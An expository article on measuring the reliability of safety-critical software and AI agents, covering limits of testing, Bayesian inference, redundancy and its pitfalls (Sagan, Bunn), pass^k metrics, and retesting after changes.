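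Butler and Finelli (1993), writing at NASA about programs that control aircraft, conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments can disprove independence between failures but can never establish it for extremely reliable software. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, a majority vote among them fails about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably contain no joint failure, and the failure rate estimated by assuming independence would be more than 300 times too low.

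Testing such software as a whole is no easier. If a system fails once in 10 billion hours, even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

### What prior evidence and proof can add

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results come in. A tester who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. Reaching even odds for a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. A development method's good track record adds little, because the same kind of calculation gives a method that has succeeded on ten systems out of ten only a 92% chance of succeeding on the next.

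Stronger prior evidence can shorten a test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, then assumes the most pessimistic prior distribution that fits this belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible.

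Prior confidence has to be high to reduce the number of trials much. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and assumes that otherwise it fails just over once in 1,000 uses. About 750 clean trials then make the tester 95% sure that the program has three nines. A tester who starts out 50% sure needs about 2,900 trials, only slightly fewer than the 3,000 needed without prior evidence.

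Formal proof can help in systems with two channels. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A and a channel B so simple that it may be perfect. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, the worst case is that B fails whenever A does. The system's probability of failure is therefore at most

probability that A fails × probability that B is not perfect

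Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, stress that A's failure rate times the probability that B is imperfect is a valid upper bound on the system's failure rate, although the product of the two channels' failure rates is not. If A fails once in 1,000 uses and analysts are 99% sure that B is perfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000 uses. This is an average over two possibilities: a 99% chance that the system never fails, and a 1% chance that it fails as often as A. For an agent that makes payments, a spending limit written in a few lines of ordinary code could serve as channel B against overspending.

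The 99% needs separate evidence. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that evidence of perfection can count, but complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerns the program that checks the results. If that program misses a third of all failures, n tests with no reported failures limit the failure rate to 4.5/n instead of 3/n.

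Another option is to require less reliability from each component. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability than that had to have separate protection.

### How redundancy hides decay

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. A redundant system can later lose a component and still work, so its users may not notice the loss. The table assumes that three copies vote, that they fail independently, that their wrong answers match, and that two of them each err 1% of the time.

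| Third copy | Vote is wrong | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Errs 1% of the time | 0.03% | 3% |
| Errs 10% of the time | 0.2% | 12% |
| Always errs | 2% | almost 100% |

When one copy has failed, the system errs twice as often as a single component would, because both remaining copies have to be right. Users still get a right answer 98% of the time, but a record of disagreements between the copies would reveal the fault within a few uses.

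Spares that normally sit idle are harder to monitor. Downer describes the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a main moving part and a second one in reserve. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the reserve part moved so rarely that it could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure from disaster.

Operators of a redundant system should therefore log three things:

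- **Disagreements, counted for each copy.** A rise for one copy suggests that it is failing. A sudden fall across all copies is also suspicious, because they may have started to share something, such as the same underlying model.
- **Corrections by votes, codes and retries.** If these rise while users see no more failures than before, the components are getting worse and the safety margin is shrinking.
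- **Time since each spare last did real work.** Spares include backup models and procedures for undoing an agent's actions.

Suppose a spare breaks once every ten years on average, and only a test reveals the failure. With yearly tests, the spare is broken about 5% of the time. With monthly tests and prompt repairs, this falls to about 0.4%, so more frequent testing adds a nine to the spare's availability.

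### Sagan's argument against adding more

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure, and gave three reasons.

An extra component can destroy the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's illustration, in which 40% of engine failures also disable every other engine on the aircraft. Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights and the aircraft can fly on one engine. It then loses all power on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four. An ordinary common cause of failure limits the benefit of extra copies, but here each engine after the second makes the aircraft less reliable. An extra guard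 who secretly works for the attackers poses the same kind of risk.

Sagan's second reason is that people try less hard when they expect others to do the job. The third is that they take more risks when they trust a backup. Sagan applies this to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their objection to launching in the cold after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold had stiffened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed. Other accounts attribute the decision more to pressure to launch or to NASA's rules and culture.

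Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the most specific reply. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed only one assumption, making each added guard multiply every guard's chance by 0.85. The force's chance of stopping an attack then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. No public data show which assumption is closer to the truth, so Bunn proposes measuring the effect of added guards in mock attacks.

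Later work also gives Sagan only partial support. In the simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2007), infiltrators made added guards counterproductive. Reduced effort wasted resources and made infiltration worse, but overconfidence alone did not reverse the gain from adding guards. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that Sagan overemphasized redundancy's pitfalls, while *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) calls redundancy one of the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. Tandem's computers are a clear counterexample among machines, since their duplicate hardware kept nearly all hardware faults from interrupting service.

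Sagan's argument shows that extra redundancy can do harm, but not how often it does. Software developers can adapt Bunn's test by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many reach the user with and without the extra check. If human reviewers catch fewer planted errors after developers add a verifier, the reviewers may be relying on it too much.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

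An agent that handles the same kind of request every day has to succeed repeatedly. Pass^k measures this as the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Coverage requires only one success in k runs.

Two agents with the same average success can differ widely on pass^k. For example, agent A might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest.

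| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| All 4 runs succeed (pass^4) | 66% | 90% |
| All 8 runs succeed (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of 4 runs succeeds | 99.99% | 90% |

Agent A benefits more from retries with a good verifier. Without a verifier, agent B is easier to use because its developer can find the tasks it always fails and give them to someone else.

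To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task more than k times and calculates the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If seven of eight runs succeed, 35 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 50%. Simply raising the success rate of 7/8 to the fourth power gives 59%, and estimates made this way are too high on average.

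Repeated runs can't replace a variety of tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest. If a tester runs 30 tasks 100 times each, there is a 74% chance that all 3,000 runs succeed. The tester would then wrongly conclude from the 3/n rule that the agent has three nines of reliability. With 3,000 different tasks, the agent would fail about 30 times.

### What to measure again after a change

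A failure rate applies to a system in a particular environment, as Littlewood and colleagues emphasize, so a test result may no longer hold after either changes.

| What changed | What to measure again | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Error rate, shared failures and the verifier's false acceptance rate | A better model's mistakes may be harder for the same verifier to catch |
| Prompt | Error rate on reworded requests, and shared failures | Every copy may misread the new instruction |
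| Task mix | Error rate for each kind of task | The average can change even if the system doesn't |
| Tools or data formats | Success rate with timeouts, renamed fields and new date formats | The agent may rely on details that nobody specified |

Rabanser and colleagues propose tests that vary the prompt and the tools. For example, an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan", and it should still work when a database returns its columns in a different order.

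Changes in the task mix are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent fails on 0.05% of easy tasks and 1% of hard ones. If 5% of its tasks are hard, it fails on just under 0.1% of all tasks, which is three nines. If the share of hard tasks rises to 20%, it fails on 0.24%, or 2.6 nines. A developer who has recorded the error rate for each kind of task can calculate the new overall rate without another test, but a new kind of task needs new trials.

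Results from before an update can still count as evidence afterward. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that give credit for safe operation before a change if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which a new version starts with limited use and is used more as evidence of safe operation accumulates. A service with 100,000 tasks a day could send 1% of them to the new version and collect 3,000 trials in three days, although someone would still have to grade the results.
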